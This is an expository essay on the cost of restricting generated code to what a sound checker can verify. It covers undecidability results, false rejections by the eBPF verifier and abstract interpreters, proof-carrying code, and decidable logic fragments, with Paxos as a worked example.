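# Checker incompleteness and the cost of restricting generated code to what can be verified

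## How a checking gate works and why it rejects correct programs

A checking gate is a step in software development that lets code through only if a program can prove that the code has some stated property. The generator is whatever writes the code, which may be a person, a compiler, a tool that turns engineering models into C, or an AI model. The stated property is called the specification. It may be narrow, such as that the code never accesses memory outside its own buffers, or it may cover everything the code is supposed to do. The program that does the proving is called the checker, and it is sound if it accepts only code that has the property.

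A sound checker's guarantee does not depend on where the code came from, so the generator does not have to be trusted. A careless or malicious generator will have many programs rejected, but those that pass the gate cannot violate the specification. Testing gives no such guarantee because, as Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, it examines only a subset of the possible executions and misses errors in the others.

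The Linux kernel has a gate of this kind for eBPF, a system that lets users load their own small programs into the running kernel. Before a program runs, a component called the verifier checks it for out-of-bounds memory access, unreleased locks, endless loops and several other dangers. The verifier rejects any program it cannot show to be safe (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*).

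*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a gate for AI-written code that combines the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof support, with five consistency tests that rely on the AI model GPT-4. On a set of hand-made, textbook-level programs, the gate accepted none of the deliberately wrong programs and up to 87% of the correct ones, so even at best it rejected about one correct program in eight. Only the Dafny part is sound, so the gate could still accept other wrong programs.

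Two things still need trust: the checker and the specification. The usual way to make a checker trustworthy is to keep it small. Hao Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed an extension to the eBPF verifier, the eBPF Certificate Framework or BCF, that draws on automatic provers of more than 500,000 lines. The kernel does not trust them. They must deliver a certificate, a proof written out in small steps, and a kernel checker of about 5,000 lines replays it. Small turned out not to be enough. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in that checker and forged certificates that made the kernel accept unsafe programs. (Safety standards address the same worry under the name of tool qualification.)

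A weak specification can also let incorrect programs through the gate. Koenig and Leino's *Getting Started with Dafny* gives the example of a method that should return the absolute value of a number. The specification requires only that the result is never negative, so a method that always returns 0 passes.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. A checker's usefulness in practice depends on how much correct code it accepts, but every automatic checker rejects some programs that have the property it checks for. This failure is called incompleteness, and each such rejection is a false rejection. Cousot notes that engineering cannot eliminate all false rejections, because the underlying questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every program.

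### A deductive checker on one loop

Dafny is a deductive checker: it turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and tries to prove them. Sun and colleagues use a method that finds the largest element of an array. Stripped of Dafny's syntax, with n for the length of the array a, it comes to this:

```
m := a[0];  i := 1
while i < n:
    m := max(m, a[i]);  i := i + 1
```

The specification's precondition, which every caller must guarantee, is that n ≥ 1. Its postcondition, which the code must ensure, is that m equals some element of the array and is at least as large as every element.

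The loop is the difficult part because the array may have any length, so the checker cannot follow the passes one at a time. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and after each one. For this loop the invariant has three clauses: i lies between 0 and n; m ≥ a[k] for every position k below i; and m = a[k] for some position k below i. The last two clauses together mean that m is the maximum of the part already scanned.

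With the invariant in place, the checker can reduce the loop to a few verification conditions, formulas whose truth implies that the code meets its specification. Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015), in *Your Proof Fails?*, trace the reduction to Dijkstra's weakest precondition calculus. The loop gives rise to three:

- Entry: if n ≥ 1, m = a[0] and i = 1, then the invariant holds.
- Preservation: if the invariant holds and i < n, then it still holds with max(m, a[i]) in place of m and i + 1 in place of i.
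- Exit: if the invariant holds and i ≥ n, then the postcondition holds.

The clause about i is needed when the loop exits, because together with i ≥ n it forces i = n. The statements about the scanned part then apply to the whole array. Dafny also proves that the loop ends and that every array index is in range, which requires n ≥ 1 so that a[0] exists.

These formulas go to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for statements about numbers, arrays and similar data. The solver searches for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it can show that none exist, it has proved the condition.

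If we delete the clause that m equals some scanned element, the code still returns the maximum. But outside the loop the checker reasons only from the invariant, and the weakened invariant allows m = 10 for the array [3, 7]. The exit condition is then false as a formula, so Dafny must reject the method, even though no run could produce that 10. Leino (2017), in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny*, explains that the user supplies invariants and, where necessary, lemmas, and the verifier fills in the steps between.

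### Proof assistants and abstract interpretation

A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle requires much more work from the proof's author, who writes the argument step by step for the assistant to check. This method can prove properties that no solver would prove unaided, but the proofs are long. Cai and colleagues used Lean to build a verified replacement for the 5,000-line BCF checker. Their proof that the new C code matches its mathematical description is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of its time and memory bounds takes another 12,863.

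Abstract interpretation, by contrast, asks the programmer for little or nothing. Deductive methods require the user to provide the invariants, whereas a static analyser computes them from the program text, using abstractions that its designers fixed beforehand (Cousot, 2005). A common abstraction is the interval, which keeps only the smallest and largest values a variable can take instead of the exact set.

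The result covers every real execution, which makes the method sound, but it usually covers some impossible ones too. Suppose x can only be 2 or 10 and the program divides by x − 5. The division is safe because the divisor is either −3 or 5. However, the interval for the divisor is [−3, 5], which contains 0, so the analyser raises an alarm. A finer abstraction would avoid this alarm but would generally take more computing.

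### Two writes into an 800-byte buffer

The eBPF verifier works mainly by abstract interpretation, and Cai and colleagues give a small program that it wrongly rejects. The program records two stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress), one for the user's process and one for the kernel, and stores them back to back in an 800-byte buffer. To write each trace, the program calls a helper function that takes a starting address and a maximum length, writes at most that many bytes, and returns the number written or a negative error code.

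The first call may write up to 800 bytes from the start of the buffer and returns a number, u. If u is negative the program stops, so afterwards u lies between 0 and 800. The second call starts at byte u and may write up to 800 − u bytes, which is the space left. If the first trace took 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300, has 500 bytes available and ends at byte 800 at the latest. The limit is u + (800 − u) = 800 for every possible u, so the program is safe.

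The verifier keeps a separate interval for each register, and its calculation goes as follows:

- the offset u lies in [0, 800];
- the length 800 − u lies in [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800];
- the end of the write, offset plus length, lies in [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600].

The verifier rejects the program because 1600 exceeds 800. The access could reach byte 1600 only if u were 800 in the offset and 0 in the length at once, which is impossible. The verifier cannot rule this out from the intervals because it did not record that the offset and length depend on the same u. Some abstractions do track relations between variables, but Cai and colleagues consider them impractical inside the kernel because of their running time and the code they would add.

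Kernel developers have known about this case since at least April 2018. Yonghong Song had written the program as a test, and the version that Starovoitov (2018) reviewed in *tools/bpf* has a comment setting out the same faulty sum. Song worked around the problem by doubling the buffer to 1,600 bytes, which the comment defends as acceptable because the program needs only one such buffer. Later the verifier rejected the test again because the compiler had put u into two registers and the verifier had no lower bound for the copy that was subtracted from 800. Starovoitov got the test through by changing the declared type of two variables from `int` to `long`. Neither change corrected an error in the program, and it is hard to see how a programmer would arrive at the second from the C source alone.

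Certificates are another way to get a correct program accepted. When the interval check fails, the extended verifier generates the formula that would have to be true for the program to be unsafe: u is between 0 and 800, and u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. A solver outside the kernel proves that no u satisfies it. For this program, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the key step cancels u against −u.

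### Three causes of a rejection

A checker can reject a program because the code is wrong. It can also reject correct code because the annotations, the text that helps the checker, are missing or too weak, or because the checker cannot complete the proof even with adequate annotations.

Petiot and colleagues show all three on one C program, which they could prove fully correct before altering it. The program works on arrays whose first element is 0 and in which each element exceeds the one before by at most 1. It increases one element by 1, and part of the proof is that this addition cannot overflow. If the programmer adds 2 by mistake, the code is wrong. If a loop annotation states too broadly which variables the loop may change, the code is correct but the annotation is too weak. If the programmer leaves out a lemma stating that no element is larger than its position in the array, the provers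 cannot rule out the overflow, even though it still cannot happen. In each case the proof fails at one or both of the same two places.

They also try leaving out a precondition, and they group that case with incorrect code. This seems right because, without the precondition, the specification allows inputs on which the program fails. The rejection is therefore correct, even though the repair is one line of annotation.

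Weak annotations and a weak checker are harder to tell apart than the classification suggests. The missing lemma counts as a limit of the provers, yet the fix is to write the lemma down. The ordinary eBPF verifier is too weak to accept the 800-byte program, but with certificates the program lacks only a proof, which a solver can supply. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, a guide for users of the SPARK language, divides the checker's failures into limits of its model of the language, timeouts and provers that are not powerful enough, and acknowledges that these can be hard to distinguish from missing annotations. It lists floating-point arithmetic and formulas with multiplication, division or exponentiation as difficult for the provers. Its remedies include adding an unproved assumption, which gets the code accepted but makes that part of the guarantee depend on the programmer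 being right.

Telling the causes of a rejection apart takes extra work because error messages rarely distinguish them. *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) describes a tool that, given a faulty maximum function, reports only that a postcondition might be violated. For eBPF, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* and found that the error marks where checking stopped, not where the program lost a fact needed for the proof. A generator that treats every rejection as a sign of a bug will start rewriting correct code.

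Petiot and colleagues use tests to diagnose why a proof failed. They first search for an input on which the running program violates one of its annotations. If they find one, the code and specification disagree. If not, they look for an input that exposes a weak annotation. They attribute the failure to the prover only if both searches cover every path and find nothing. In their initial experiments, this method diagnosed most failures.

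### The five parts of the checkability tax

The checkability tax is how much more it takes to produce code that a sound checker accepts than to produce correct code. Rejections of wrong code do not count towards the tax, since the gate is meant to catch errors. The tax has five parts.

Lost acceptance is the correct code that never gets through, along with the attempts spent on it.

Proofs and annotations are the text that a person or program must write so that the checker can verify the code. The amount is substantial even in easy cases. In the original Dafny version of the maximum method, the precondition, postconditions and invariant take up six lines, and only five lines do any computing.

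Lost expressiveness means that the rules exclude some correct programs from the start. The eBPF verifier prevents deadlock, in which two programs each wait for a lock that the other holds, by forbidding any program to hold two locks at once, even though many could do so safely. A generator can learn this rule in advance, which makes it easier to handle than an unpredictable rejection, but designs that require holding two locks at once are still unavailable.

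Adding run-time checks to a program can satisfy the checker, but it makes the program slower or increases its memory use. The eBPF Foundation describes ePass, a system that inserts run-time checks into eBPF programs to handle cases that static analysis alone would reject.

Checking time, the time that the checker and its provers take, varies widely. Cai and colleagues measured 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the certificates they checked in the kernel, while Hao Sun reports just under three seconds for the largest certificate, which is 8.4 megabytes. Finding the proof takes additional time, and AdaCore's guide advises users to keep raising the provers' effort limit until they find no more proofs.

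A developer can often choose which burden to accept after a false rejection. Song's test got past the checker by setting aside 800 bytes of memory that it didn't use. With certificates, the same program would keep its original buffer but need a solver run and an 852-byte proof. A developer who knew of neither remedy would have had to drop the second stack trace.

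## What undecidability implies about the cost of checkable code

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such an algorithm existed, a program could run it on the program's own text and then do the opposite of the answer, making the answer wrong. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the result to nearly every property a checking gate might look for.

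Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, meaning the result it returns for each input, and not to properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Let A be a program that has the property, and assume that a program which runs forever on every input lacks it. (If it has the property, apply the argument to the opposite property.) To find out whether a program P halts on an input w, build a new program Q and give it to the checker:

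```
Q(x):
    run P on w and discard the result
    return A(x)
```

If P halts on w, Q returns what A returns, so Q has the property. If P doesn't halt on w, Q never returns, so it lacks the property. A checker that was always right about Q would therefore solve the halting problem.

The same construction works for memory safety, which depends on what happens during a run and not only on the result. Q runs P inside an interpreter that cannot touch outside memory, then writes past the end of a buffer. Q is safe exactly when P runs forever. So no checker for a non-trivial property of behaviour can be sound, complete and certain to finish.

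A sound checker for memory safety cannot accept every safe program, even if it is allowed to run forever on unsafe ones. If it could, we could solve the halting problem by running P on w and the checker on Q side by side. Eventually either P would halt or the checker would accept Q, which would show that P never halts. If every safe program had a safety proof in some sound proof system, a program that searched through all possible proofs would be such a checker. So in any sound proof system, however strong, some safe programs have no safety proof.

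### Equivalent programs with different verdicts

Rice's theorem leaves open which correct programs a checker will reject. Abstract interpretation has a more detailed theory. An analysis is complete for a program if abstracting throughout the calculation loses no more information than abstracting only the exact result. For example, an interval analysis is complete if calculating with intervals throughout gives the same interval as finding the program's exact set of results and then taking the smallest interval that contains it. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues note in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* that only straightforward abstractions are complete for all programs and inputs, and *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) describes completeness as rare in practice.

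Whether an analysis is complete can depend on how the programmer wrote the code. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Extensionality*, compare two loops:

```
P:  x := 10;  while x > 0:  x := x - 1
Q:  x := 10;  while x > 1:  x := x - 2
```

P and Q both end with x = 0, and in both, the interval for x at the loop test grows to [0, 10]. P's loop stops when x ≤ 0, which leaves [0, 0], so the analysis proves that x is 0. Q's loop stops when x ≤ 1, which leaves [0, 1], so the analysis can't rule out x = 1. If the specification requires x = 0, a gate based on this analysis accepts P and rejects Q.

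The second loop only ever produces even numbers, so 1 is missing from the actual values, but the interval includes it. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015), in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, trace this kind of imprecision to tests that split the range at such a gap. They also show that adding harmless code can make an analysis less precise. If a loop counts x down from 9 to 0 in steps of 1, and an added variable y counts up from 0, y ends at 9, but intervals can prove only that y is at least 0. As with the 800-byte buffer, intervals don't track how two quantities change together. An abstraction called octagons, which also tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables, is precise at this loop's test.

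Better engineering can't remove this dependence on style. Bruni and colleagues prove that every non-trivial abstract interpretation gives different results for some pair of equivalent programs. The two trivial cases are an exact analysis, which no algorithm can carry out in general, and an analysis that gives no information about any program.

For most standard abstractions they also give a recipe for spoiling any program without changing what it does. Applied to the single statement x := x + 1, it produces this:

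```
if x = 1 or x = 3:
    if x ≠ 1 and x ≠ 3:  y := 2;  x := 0
    else:                x := x + 1
else:
    x := x + 1
```

The assignments to y and to 0 can never run. But if x starts as 1 or 3, its interval is [1, 3], which contains 2, so the analysis treats the dead branch as reachable. It computes a final interval of [0, 4] for x, although x can only end as 2 or 4.

The opposite change has no equally general method. For a class of abstractions on which the analysis always finishes, Bruni and colleagues prove that no algorithm can turn every imprecisely analysed program into an equivalent one that is free of false alarms. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because a precise analysis of the converted program would show whether a run produces any result at all. A tool can still repair many particular programs.

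A generator can still find out whether a given program passes by running the analyser, but it has no dependable way to tell whether an alarm is real. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that, for any non-trivial abstraction, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that the analysis handles without losing precision. So any style guide, however long, will either exclude some of these programs or allow others on which false alarms are possible.

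In practice, checkers are probably more likely to accept conventional code. Giacobazzi and colleagues describe how a designer tunes an analyser on a set of representative programs and accepts imprecision elsewhere, so that the imprecision appears mainly in unusual or pathological code. If so, a generator's acceptance rate depends on its style as well as its correctness, and the same checker could accept code at quite different rates from two generators that make equally few mistakes.

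### One accepted program per task

This need not matter much to a generator, because any program that does the task will do. Rejecting Q does little harm if the generator can write P instead. So the number of correct programs that a gate rejects is a poor measure of how much it hinders the generator. It matters more whether each task has an accepted program, whether the generator can find it, and how much longer or slower it is than the program the generator would otherwise have written.

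Any program can be rewritten so that a very simple checker can verify its memory safety. The rewritten program tests each memory access before making it and stops if the access would be out of bounds, so the checker only has to confirm that all the tests are there. A program that was already safe returns the same results as before, but runs more slowly.

*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) proves something similar for abstract interpretation. It considers the programs for which a given abstraction loses no precision on a fixed set of inputs. No algorithm can list exactly these programs. But under conditions that most common abstractions meet, a decidable subset of them contains at least one program for every function that any of them computes.

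Each representative is a program wrapped in code that withholds some outputs. In one example, the chosen inputs are 0 and 10, and the original program returns 100 on input 7 and runs forever on any other input. The analysis approximates the chosen inputs by the interval [0, 10], which contains 7, so it predicts 100 as a possible result even though neither chosen input produces it. The wrapped program never returns anything, which removes the mismatch without changing the results for 0 and 10.

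This is less useful to a generator than it sounds, because the wrapped program must work out at run time what the original does on the chosen inputs before it can release a result. The theorem also concerns the best analysis the abstraction permits, and an actual analyser that works through the code statement by statement may do worse.

If a gate accepts only programs that always terminate, some functions that an always-terminating program can compute have no accepted program at all. To show this, number the accepted programs q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, and define a function d by d(x) = qₓ(x) + 1. An ordinary program can compute d, and it always terminates because every accepted program does. But d differs from each program qₓ at the input x, so no accepted program computes it. An interpreter for the accepted programs can't be accepted either, since one extra line would turn it into a program for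 d.

### Blum's size theorem

Even when the gate accepts programs for a task, the shortest of them may be enormous. Manuel Blum proved this in *On the Size of Machines* (1967). The relevant version of his result applies to a restricted language in which every program terminates and which can express finite lookup tables. For any increasing computable function h, such as h(n) = 2ⁿ or one that grows far faster, and for every large enough n, there is a task that an ordinary program solves in at most n symbols but every solution in the restricted language has more than h(n) symbols.

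A short diagonal argument proves it. For a given n, write an ordinary program Dₙ that works as follows:

1. List all programs of the restricted language with at most h(n) symbols, and number them q₀ to qₖ₋₁.
2. If the input x is below k, run qₓ on x and return the result plus 1.
3. For any other input, return 0.

Dₙ always terminates because each program it runs terminates. Its output differs from that of every listed program on at least one input, so no restricted program of h(n) symbols or fewer computes the same function. A longer restricted program does, because Dₙ returns something other than 0 for only finitely many inputs, and a huge table could store those results. The text of Dₙ is the same for every n except for the digits of n, so its length grows only logarithmically with n. Once n is large enough, Dₙ fits within n symbols.

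Comparable gaps occur between much simpler kinds of machine. A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack, used to describe parsing. Deterministic ones have at most one possible move at each point, so they are easier to run than nondeterministic ones, which may have several. *On the Recursion-Theoretic Complexity of Relative Succinctness of Representations of Languages* (Hay, 1982) recounts Valiant's 1976 proof that, even for languages a deterministic automaton can recognise, no computable function of the size of a nondeterministic automaton bounds the size of the smallest equivalent deterministic one.

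Blum's theorem is a reason to be careful about building the termination guarantee into the language. The alternative is to accept programs in an ordinary language, each with a separate proof that it terminates. Anyone who can prove that programs in the restricted language always terminate can prove the same of Dₙ in a few more lines, so the giant table is unnecessary. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) describes how the proof assistant NuPRL took this approach, with termination proofs that are separate from the code and do not affect how it runs, but may be large.

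### Gödel's speed-up theorem

How large a proof must be depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable factor. The usual illustration takes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and a sentence G that refers to itself: "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googol symbols." (A googol is 10¹⁰⁰.)

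If G had such a short proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the short proof exists, by writing it out and checking it. This would refute G, so the axioms would contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, then G has no short proof and is therefore true. It does have a long proof, because only finitely many texts are shorter than a googol symbols and a proof can check them one at a time. So the shortest proof of G in Peano arithmetic has at least a googol symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the reasoning in this paragraph becomes a proof of G, which would be of ordinary length even when written out in full. Replacing the googol with the values of ever faster-growing computable functions makes the difference in length as large as we like.

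A gate's designers therefore affect proof length when they choose its logic. A stronger logic never lengthens the shortest proof and sometimes shortens it drastically, but the gate's users must then trust more axioms.

No choice of logic makes proof length predictable, however. Suppose that some computable function of a program's size bounded the length of its shortest safety proof, for every program that has one. A checker could then try all proofs up to the bound, reject the program if none worked, and always finish. A program could run this checker on its own text, write outside its buffer if the checker accepts, and stop harmlessly if the checker rejects. If the checker accepted, the proof system would have proved an unsafe program safe. If the checker rejected, the program would be safe and stop after finitely many steps, so a complete record of its run would be a safety proof, and the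 checker should have found a proof within the bound.

A code generator can detect that a search for a proof has failed so far, but it cannot, in general, determine from the program's size when further searching would be pointless.

### Proof-carrying code

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) uses that difference to screen code. The recipient of the code publishes a safety policy and a logic. The producer writes the code, supplies invariants for its loops, and attaches a proof. The recipient's software derives a formula from the code that, if true, implies that the code obeys the policy. A small checker then confirms that the attached proof proves this formula. If someone alters the package in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

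Having the producer supply a proof moves the difficulty to the producer, though it does not get around undecidability. The recipient's check always finishes, and the time it takes depends mainly on the length of the proof. The recipient now rejects a safe program only if it has no proof in the chosen logic or the producer hasn't found one. The producer is usually better placed to find a proof. A compiler, for instance, has just used the types in the source program to generate machine code, while a recipient with only the machine code would have to reconstruct them.

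Early results were encouraging for simple safety properties. Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method in 1996 on network packet filters written by hand in assembly language. The kernel validated each filter once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran it without run-time checks.

Proof size was more of a problem. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula and Rahul, 2001) deals with type safety for machine code compiled from Java. Its certificates averaged 12% of the size of the code, a 30-fold reduction, which implies that the earlier proofs were more than three times as large as the programs. The newer certificates are strings of bits that record which rule the checker should apply wherever it has a choice. Because they are not full proofs, the checker has to do more of the work. The eBPF certificates contain the written-out steps, as the earlier proofs did.

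All these figures are for type and memory safety, where the proof tends to follow the structure of the code, so they are weak evidence about proofs that a program does everything it is supposed to do.

### What the theorems leave open about ordinary software

The impossibility proofs work by constructing a program, such as Dₙ, to defeat a particular checker or language, and nobody asks a generator for such a program. A theorem that guarantees a very high checkability tax on one task somewhere in an infinite list is compatible with a tax close to zero on every task that people actually set, or with a heavy tax on all of them. The proofs don't show how often high-tax tasks arise in practice, so estimating the tax requires observing real projects and tools.

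Ordinary code is probably easier to verify, because a programmer usually has some reason for believing that a loop stops or an index stays in range, and that reason is the outline of a proof. This is less certain for code that a generator found by trial and error against a set of tests, because there may be no such reason behind it.

On termination, *nobody's shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum user, goes further and argues that forbidding non-termination should generally be safe. Useful algorithms terminate in practice, the post argues, and where one might not, a programmer would add a hard cutoff or divide the work into bounded steps anyway, which adds little to the program's size. This seems right as a reply to Blum's theorem, but it changes the task, because the new program may stop and report that it doesn't know. If the specification requires an answer every time, someone must still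 prove that the cutoff is never reached, which can be as hard as the original termination proof.

Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to a program on a real computer, because the computer has finite memory and a checker could in principle go through every state. But a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so checking them all is impractical. A false rejection may have little to do with the halting problem. An eBPF program, for example, has fixed memory and must finish, so whether its accesses stay in bounds is decidable in principle. The eBPF verifier still rejected the safe 800-byte program, because its analysis has to use little enough computation to run inside the kernel.

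## Decidable fragments and what they cannot express

One response to undecidability is to limit the formulas that a checker has to prove. A decidable fragment is a part of a logic for which some algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. If all of a program's verification conditions fall inside such a fragment, a prover that uses this algorithm can decide every one of them, given enough time, though the checker can still reject a correct program if its annotations are too weak.

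The complexity figures below are for the solver's search for values that make a condition false.

### Linear integer arithmetic

Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger proved decidable in 1929, covers statements about whole numbers that use addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A formula may multiply a variable by a fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x, but not by another variable.

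The worst-case time to decide a formula in full Presburger arithmetic grows at least doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Haase (2014), in *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy*, notes that the part without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") is only NP-complete, and that practical applications mostly use it. A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

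The bound for the 800-byte buffer, u + (800 − u) ≤ 800, is inside the fragment, but the bound for an image buffer can easily fall outside it. If an image has h rows of w pixels, the pixel in row i and column j is at position i·w + j, which must be less than h·w. When w is a variable, this condition contains products of variables, which make the problem undecidable even without quantifiers.

If the width is always 640, the programmer can replace w with 640, which makes the condition linear. Otherwise, the programmer can separately prove the lemma that i·w + w ≤ h·w whenever i < h. The solver then treats i·w and h·w as the unknowns p and q. It can derive p + j < q from p + w ≤ q and j < w using only linear arithmetic.

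Small extensions to a decidable theory can differ greatly in how much they increase the time needed to decide it. *The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers* (Benedikt, Chistikov and Mansutti, 2023) proves that Presburger arithmetic with an added test for powers of 2 is decidable in triply exponential time, similar to the best known quantifier-elimination method for the plain theory. With a function that computes 2ˣ, the theory is still decidable, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

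### Bit vectors

In Presburger arithmetic, x + 1 is always greater than x, but a computer's integers wrap round to a low value when they overflow. Bit-vector formulas model this behaviour by giving every variable a fixed number of bits. They may use multiplication, division, shifts and bitwise operations as well as addition.

For example, a binary search needs the midpoint of two positions, lo and hi. With 32-bit unsigned integers, (lo + hi)/2 is wrong when both are 2³¹, because the sum wraps to 0. A solver can find this failure and prove that lo + (hi − lo)/2 lies between lo and hi when lo ≤ hi.

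The complexity of deciding a bit-vector formula depends on how one measures its length. *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* (Jonáš and Strejček, 2016) lists the quantifier-free problem as NP-complete if a 64-bit variable counts as 64 symbols, but NEXPTIME-complete if the width counts only as the digits "64". NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Solvers' standard input format writes widths as decimal numbers, so seven digits can declare a variable with a million bits. Ordinary code uses small widths, so the NP-completeness result is more relevant to it.

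The fragment cannot express that the midpoint formula is correct for every width, because each variable needs a stated width. The usual workaround is to check the formula separately at 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits.

### The array property fragment

*What's Decidable About Arrays?* (Bradley, Manna and Sipma, 2005) identifies a decidable fragment that allows restricted use of "for all" over array positions. A formula may say that whenever some positions satisfy a guard, the elements at those positions satisfy a constraint. The guard may use ≤ or = to compare positions with each other and with other linear expressions. The constraint may use a quantified position i only to read an element, as in a[i]. Arithmetic on i is forbidden, which rules out a[i + 1].

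To decide such a formula, the solver replaces "for all positions" with a finite list of relevant positions, taken from the formula's bounds and reads. With m positions and k quantified variables, this makes mᵏ copies of the quantified condition. For a fixed k, the problem is NP-complete if the constraints on elements are in NP.

The invariant of the Dafny maximum method has two array clauses, m ≥ a[k] for every k below i and m = a[k] for some k below i, and both fit the decidable fragment. Sortedness fits if the programmer writes it as "a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i ≤ j", but not as the more obvious "a[i] ≤ a[i + 1] for every i". If formulas could relate neighbouring elements freely, an array could record the successive states of any computation, and deciding the formulas would again require solving the halting problem.

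Some properties stay outside the fragment even when rephrased. In the C program that Petiot and colleagues studied, each array element exceeds the one before by at most 1. Stated for pairs of elements, this becomes a[j] ≤ a[i] + (j − i), which is also outside the fragment because it uses positions as values. The user can state the rule for the few positions that a proof needs, but has to supply a lemma for any consequence that requires induction along the array.

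Joining two arrays causes the same difficulty. If c consists of an array of length n followed by b, then c[n + i] = b[i], which adds n to a quantified position. According to *A Solver for Arrays with Concatenation*, no decision procedure existed for goals that involve joining and slicing, so the paper provides a dedicated solver.

### Effectively propositional logic

Formulas in effectively propositional logic (EPR) contain constants and relations, such as "node n belongs to group q", but no arithmetic or functions, and every "there exists" must come before every "for all". A solver can replace each "there exists" with a new constant and each "for all" with one copy per constant, which leaves a finite formula without quantifiers. Deciding satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. If a counterexample exists, there is one with no more objects than the total number of constants and existential quantifiers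 in the formula.

*Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) uses a more permissive version of EPR that divides objects into sorts, such as nodes and rounds. An arrow goes from sort A to sort B whenever a formula says that for every A there exists a B, or contains a function from A to B. Checking the formula is decidable if the arrows form no cycle. "Every group contains a node" creates an arrow from group to node, which forms no cycle by itself. "Every node has a successor node" creates an arrow from node back to node, which is a cycle. Starting from one node, the solver must consider its successor, that node's successor, and so on without end.

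Paxos, a family of protocols by which computers agree on one value despite failures, relies on majorities. EPR can't express counting, so it can't define a majority as more than half of the nodes. It can express that any two majorities share a node, which is the only property of majorities that the safety proof uses. Padon and colleagues therefore call these groups quorums and take this property as an axiom. They also replace round numbers with a total order, defined by four axioms. Both replacements are sound because the axioms hold for actual majorities and round numbers, but a proof that depends on some other fact about numbers will fail.

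### Re-encoding Paxos

Paxos runs in numbered rounds, each with an owner that can propose a value. The owner of round r first asks nodes to join. A node that joins promises to take no further part in lower rounds and reports its latest vote. Once a quorum has joined, the owner proposes the value from the reported vote with the highest round number, or any value if no node reported one. A value is decided when a quorum votes for it in the same round. The safety property is that nodes never decide two different values.

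Write ack(n, r, s, w) for the message by which node n joins round r and reports that its last vote was for w in round s. The central part of the invariant says that a new proposal can't conflict with an earlier decision:

```
for all rounds r1, r2, values v1, v2 and quorums q:
  if proposed(r2, v2) and r1 < r2 and v1 ≠ v2,
  then there exist a node n, rounds r, s and a value w with
    member(n, q), not voted(n, r1, v1), r > r1, ack(n, r, s, w)
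```

In words, every quorum contains a node that did not vote for v1 in round r1 and can no longer do so, because it has since joined a higher round. There is an arrow from each of the sorts round, value and quorum to each of the sorts node, round and value. Two of these nine arrows, round to round and value to value, lead from a sort back to itself. When the solver applies the formula to one round, it obtains another round, to which it can apply the formula again.

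The proof doesn't need to know which higher round the node joined, or what it reported. Padon and colleagues add a derived relation, left(n, r1), which is true when some message ack(n, r, s, w) with r > r1 exists. The model stores this relation as part of its state. Whenever a node joins round r, automatically generated code marks it as having left every round below r. The end of the formula becomes:

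```
  then there exists a node n with
    member(n, q), not voted(n, r1, v1), left(n, r1)
```

The remaining arrows all lead to node. But the protocol's rule for making a proposal also requires that for every node n in the quorum there exist a round s and a value w with ack(n, r, s, w). This creates arrows from node to round and from node to value, which form cycles with the arrows in the other direction. A second derived relation, joined(n, r), records that n has joined round r but omits the vote n reported. The rule then becomes "for every node n in the quorum, joined(n, r)", with no "there exists".

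The arrows no longer form a cycle, but the solver rejected the invariant and produced a counterexample with one node and two rounds. The node had voted for v1 in the first round. According to `joined`, it had also entered the second round, but no matching message existed. The owner therefore saw no reported vote and proposed v2. The real protocol can't reach this state, but the invariant didn't exclude it.

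Padon and colleagues fixed this by changing how the model picks the value to propose, from the highest vote that the quorum's nodes reported to the highest vote they had actually cast before round r. The two votes are the same in every reachable state, because a node reports its latest vote truthfully and then never votes below r. The solver confirmed this with the help of an auxiliary invariant, and both checks were in EPR. Adding the definition of joined to the invariant would have been the more obvious repair, but it would have brought back "for every node there exists a round", and the cycle with it.

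Two further facts completed the proof:

- a node that has joined a round has left every lower round;
- a node that has sent an ack message for a round has joined that round.

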